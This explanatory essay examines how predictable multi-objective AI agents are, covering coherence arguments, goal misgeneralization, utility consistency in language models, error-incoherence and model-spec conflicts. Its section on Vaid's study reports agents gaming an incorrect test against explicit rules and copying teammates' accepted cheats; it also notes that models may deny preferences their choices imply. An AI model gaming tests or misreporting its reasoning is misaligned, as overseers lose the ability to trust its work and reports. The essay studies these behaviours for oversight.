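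A multi-drive agent's goals are harder to predict because they depend on its current state and on how much each drive counts. Suppose the field robot's reward equals the reduction in the sum of squared deviations from its set-points. If its charge is 4 units too low and its motors are 3 units too hot, restoring one unit of charge gives a reward of 16 − 9 = 7 and cooling by one unit gives 9 − 4 = 5, so the robot heads for the charger. If the motors are instead 5 units too hot, cooling gives 25 − 16 = 9, so it heads for the shade. An observer who knows the formula but thinks the motors are only 3 units too hot will predict the wrong destination. Vamplew and colleagues similarly argue that understanding how an animal computes its choices isn't enough to predict them without also knowing its state and surroundings.

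The single-objective robot's route also depends on its battery, but its goal doesn't, because it recharges only to collect more samples. But set-points make it easier to predict when a robot will stop charging. An agent's recent history can also help predict its behavior, as it did with the hungry and thirsty mice.

An observer has to work out which of an agent's preferences will carry over to a new situation. This would be easier if every capable agent had one consistent set of preferences.

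### Are capable agents pushed towards one objective?

A well-known argument holds that they are. Suppose the robot prefers site A to site B, B to C, and C to A, and will use one unit of charge to reach a site it prefers. It starts at A with 10 units, moves to C, then to B, then back to A, where it has 7 units left and has gained nothing. Philosophers call this a money pump, because a trader could take a fee from the agent for each swap. A robot that settles conflicts between its drives by majority vote can have such a cycle, as the vote between collecting, driving and parking showed.

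According to the argument, an agent can rule out such losses only by acting as though it were maximising the expected value of a single utility function, and capable agents will act this way because they will avoid the losses. If this is right, agents with many drives should behave more like single-objective agents as they become more capable, and an observer could predict them by finding their utility function.

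Thornley (2023) replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the theorems usually cited for this argument proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which links expected utility to its axioms, doesn't mention losses. Other results do, but they either restrict only the agent's beliefs or assume that the agent can rank all its options.

That assumption is the weak point. An agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap between two options if it prefers neither and might still prefer neither after one is slightly improved. Let A be ten samples from the valley, A− nine samples, and B a map of the ridge. The robot prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. It first chooses whether to take A or move on. If it moves on, it chooses between A− and B, so it might end up with nine samples when it could have had ten.

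However, its preferences don't force it to do this. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, a robot that has turned down A will take B. The rule protects an agent from every money pump that exploits such gaps. Following it never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later choices.

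Such an agent avoids the losses without having a utility function, but it is harder to predict. An observer who sees only the choice between A− and B can't tell whether the robot might take A−, because that depends on whether it turned down A earlier.

Several drives can produce this kind of gap. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argues that any preferences without cycles, over a finite set of options, match those of a committee whose members can each veto a change. The committee keeps what it has unless every member accepts the alternative. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, later argued that such a committee would do better by giving up some of its vetoes. Their example has two people choosing a pizza, but it works equally well with two drives and three sites:

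| Site | Value to the sampling drive | Value to the upkeep drive |
|---|---|---|
| Crater | 2 | 1 |
| Valley | 1 | 3 |
| Ridge | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the robot is in the crater on one mission and can move only to the valley. On another, it is in the valley and can move only to the ridge. The sampling drive vetoes the first move and the upkeep drive vetoes the second, so the robot stays where it is both times. In total, the sampling drive gets 3 and the upkeep drive gets 4. If each drive gives up its veto, the robot ends up in the valley once and on the ridge once. The sampling drive then gets 4 and the upkeep drive gets 5, so both gain. The robot now ranks the ridge above the valley and the valley above the crater.

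If one opportunity comes up more often than the other, each drive can give up its veto with some probability, chosen so that the robot spends as much time in the valley as before. The drives' probability estimates for each opportunity must also match. Drives can't form a contract themselves, but Wentworth and Lorell point out that a designer, evolution or training could make the change. They present the argument as an intuitive one that still needs a rigorous proof.

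This is a good reason to expect some pressure towards a single ranking, but the pressure may be weak when such deals would bring little gain. Even a complete ranking may not help an observer much, since almost any behaviour maximises some function of the agent's whole history. To predict behaviour, the observer needs a function that is simple enough to find and stays the same in new situations.

### One reward can produce several motives

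Knowing an agent's training reward isn't enough to predict what it will pursue. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the trained agent need not pursue the reward or even represent it.

An experiment Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the same year illustrates this. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin at the far right of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent could still jump over obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so nobody could have told from the scores which goal the agent had learned.

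Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, holds that a single reward can produce many motives, each active in particular contexts. Turner and colleagues later studied an agent that had learned to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. Its one reward had produced something like two drives. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how close the cheese was.

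Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, distinguish two gaps. An agent's average behaviour can depart from its training objective, as in CoinRun, and the training objective can depart from what the designers intended. They worry that where designers specify the objective badly, the second gap will come to dominate as models become more capable. A very capable single-objective agent might then be predictable because it would reliably pursue the objective its designers had mistakenly given it.

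### How consistent are current models?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences fit a single utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that the probability of choosing it over $y$ is

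$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the gap into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better. Cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin flip. Models also valued gambles at close to the average value of their possible outcomes, and larger models came closer.

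The fitted utilities predicted models' answers less well when the models could answer freely. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time when asked questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. A model's description of its own values may also be a poor guide to its choices. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

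One result from Mazeika and colleagues suggests that a model's preferences may be inconsistent over time. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve, in which a payment's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. The curve fitted larger models better. Someone who divides a payment's value by $1 + 0.2t$, where $t$ is the delay in months, prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 in a month. They also prefer $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, but will change their mind once the 12 months have passed, much like the agent that kept putting off work. The study always compared delayed payments with an immediate one, so it did not test for this reversal directly.

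Hägele and colleagues measured a different kind of consistency. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a program must pass two tests. Model A always passes one and always fails the other, so its error-incoherence is 0%. Model B passes each test at random half the time, so its error-incoherence is 50%. Both fail half the tests on average, but only Model A's failures are predictable.

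The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks covered science questions, programming and questions about safety. On every task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This was partly because harder questions need more reasoning. But when Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were also more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

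Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend for hard questions was noisy. In a separate test, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger of these networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned their single objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

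A model with high error-incoherence can still be easy to predict. For a single test that a model passes with probability $p$, the total error is $1-p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so error-incoherence equals $p$. A model that improves from passing 50% of the time to passing 90% therefore has higher error-incoherence, although its result is easier to predict. This effect can't explain the difference between long and short attempts, which had similar accuracy, but it makes comparisons between stronger and weaker models hard to interpret.

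Critics objected to the conclusions as well as the measure. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper switches between a technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the question because other explanations also fit the results. In the discussion of the first critique, one of the "Hot Mess" researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for the measure, and that they had not studied whether errors within a single run are related. The measure would therefore count an agent as incoherent if it pursued a different wrong goal in each run, even if it stuck to that goal throughout the run.

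### How preferences can grow more consistent while errors grow less so

Mazeika and colleagues averaged many short answers and checked whether the results formed a consistent ranking, while Hägele and colleagues measured how much individual attempts differed, counting only the errors.

Suppose a model chooses $x$ over $y$ 80% of the time, $y$ over $z$ 80% of the time, and $x$ over $z$ 90% of the time. Its average preferences are consistently ordered, yet it chooses $y$ over $x$ in one answer out of five. If a task requires 20 choices and the model follows its usual preference 80% of the time, it will do so at every step in only about 1% of runs. At 99% reliability, the share of such runs rises to 82% for 20 choices but falls to 13% for 200.

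An observer may therefore be able to predict a model's tendencies across thousands of short conversations but not the outcome of one long task. Combining several attempts helps. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. But averaging can't help after an agent has deleted a file or driven off a ledge.

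### When stated values conflict

A list of an agent's objectives may not be enough to predict its behaviour if nobody has decided how to weigh them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph for a board meeting claiming, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve costs. A model can follow the instruction or protect the company from a bad decision.

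Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models differed substantially on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models disagreed widely on more than 70,000. The top priority tended to be ethical responsibility for Claude models, emotional depth for Gemini, and efficiency for OpenAI's models and Grok.

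Part of the problem lay in the written rules. OpenAI publishes a detailed specification of how its models should behave, and Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against it. All five broke the rules, or arguably broke them, on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of those where the five disagreed most. In some of these cases, the specification's principles contradicted each other. The three models that judged compliance agreed only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they read the same principle differently. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict, annotators and training algorithms have a lot of discretion in choosing between them.

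The requests were designed to cause conflict, so the figures overstate how often models disagree in ordinary use. The figures also mostly compare different models. A single model could resolve every conflict the same way and be easy to predict for anyone who had studied it. But an observer would have to learn that model's priorities by watching it, because the list of principles doesn't contain them.

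### The same model among other agents

Even a model that overseers have tested carefully can behave differently in a new setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one incorrect test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass that test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

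Agents using the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

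| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is probably due to a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents that were shown that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that were shown an empty record and not the sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

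Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that the cheat also shows them a method that works. Both probably matter. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label made a difference, but most agents still copied the cheat.

The effect depended heavily on the agent's context. When agents got a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

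These results don't show how many objectives the model has. It might have one drive to pass tests and another to obey rules, with their relative strength depending on the context, or a single habit of doing whatever gets accepted. In either case, an observer needs to know the agent's current state to predict what it will do, as with the robot's battery and motors. For a language model, that state includes everything it has read during the task.

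### What separate objectives offer an overseer

Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent with separate objectives can explain its decisions better. A single-objective agent can report only what it observed and that its action had the highest expected reward. If the objectives are separate, an overseer can see what the agent traded away and what it would have done under different priorities.

On the field robot's hot afternoon, for example, the robot drove to the charger even though the sampling learner assigned 6 to collecting and 1 to driving. If the engineers multiplied those values by $w$, the totals would be $6w - 5$ for collecting and $w + 4$ for driving, so the robot would have collected the sample if $w$ had been above 1.8. The engineers can then decide whether they agree with the robot's priorities.

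Separate records can also help an overseer locate a fault. In the deadlock between food and water, the overseer would see that both learners were relying on the same next step. But the agent doesn't need several final goals for this, since an agent that maximizes a single weighted sum can also use separate learners.

Vamplew and colleagues build on such explanations in a review-and-adjust cycle. After multi-policy learning, the agent selects one of its policies and carries it out, and an overseer reviews the outcome, either after an incident or at a regular inspection. The right adjustment depends on what went wrong:

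- If the agent made the wrong trade-off, the overseer selects another policy, and nobody has to retrain the agent.
- If its value estimates were wrong, the agent needs more training.
- If an objective was missing, the engineers have to change the system itself.

The agent can also ask for help when it isn't sure which trade-off people would want. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damage to products. If nobody is available to decide, the system can shut down safely, but if the parrot flies into the production line, the system has to act at once and report its decision for review.

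Their paper proposes the cycle but doesn't test it. The cycle would be difficult to apply to a large language model, because training usually combines the rewards into one number and the finished network has no separate value estimates to inspect. A model can write an explanation of its choice, but as Vaid notes, written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour.

Parts of the cycle have counterparts in work on language models. The stress tests by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues resemble the review stage, since they reveal conflicts that a specification's writers could resolve. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to the adjustment stage when they retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, including in situations outside the training. The retraining changed the model's overall preferences without dividing them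 into separate objectives.
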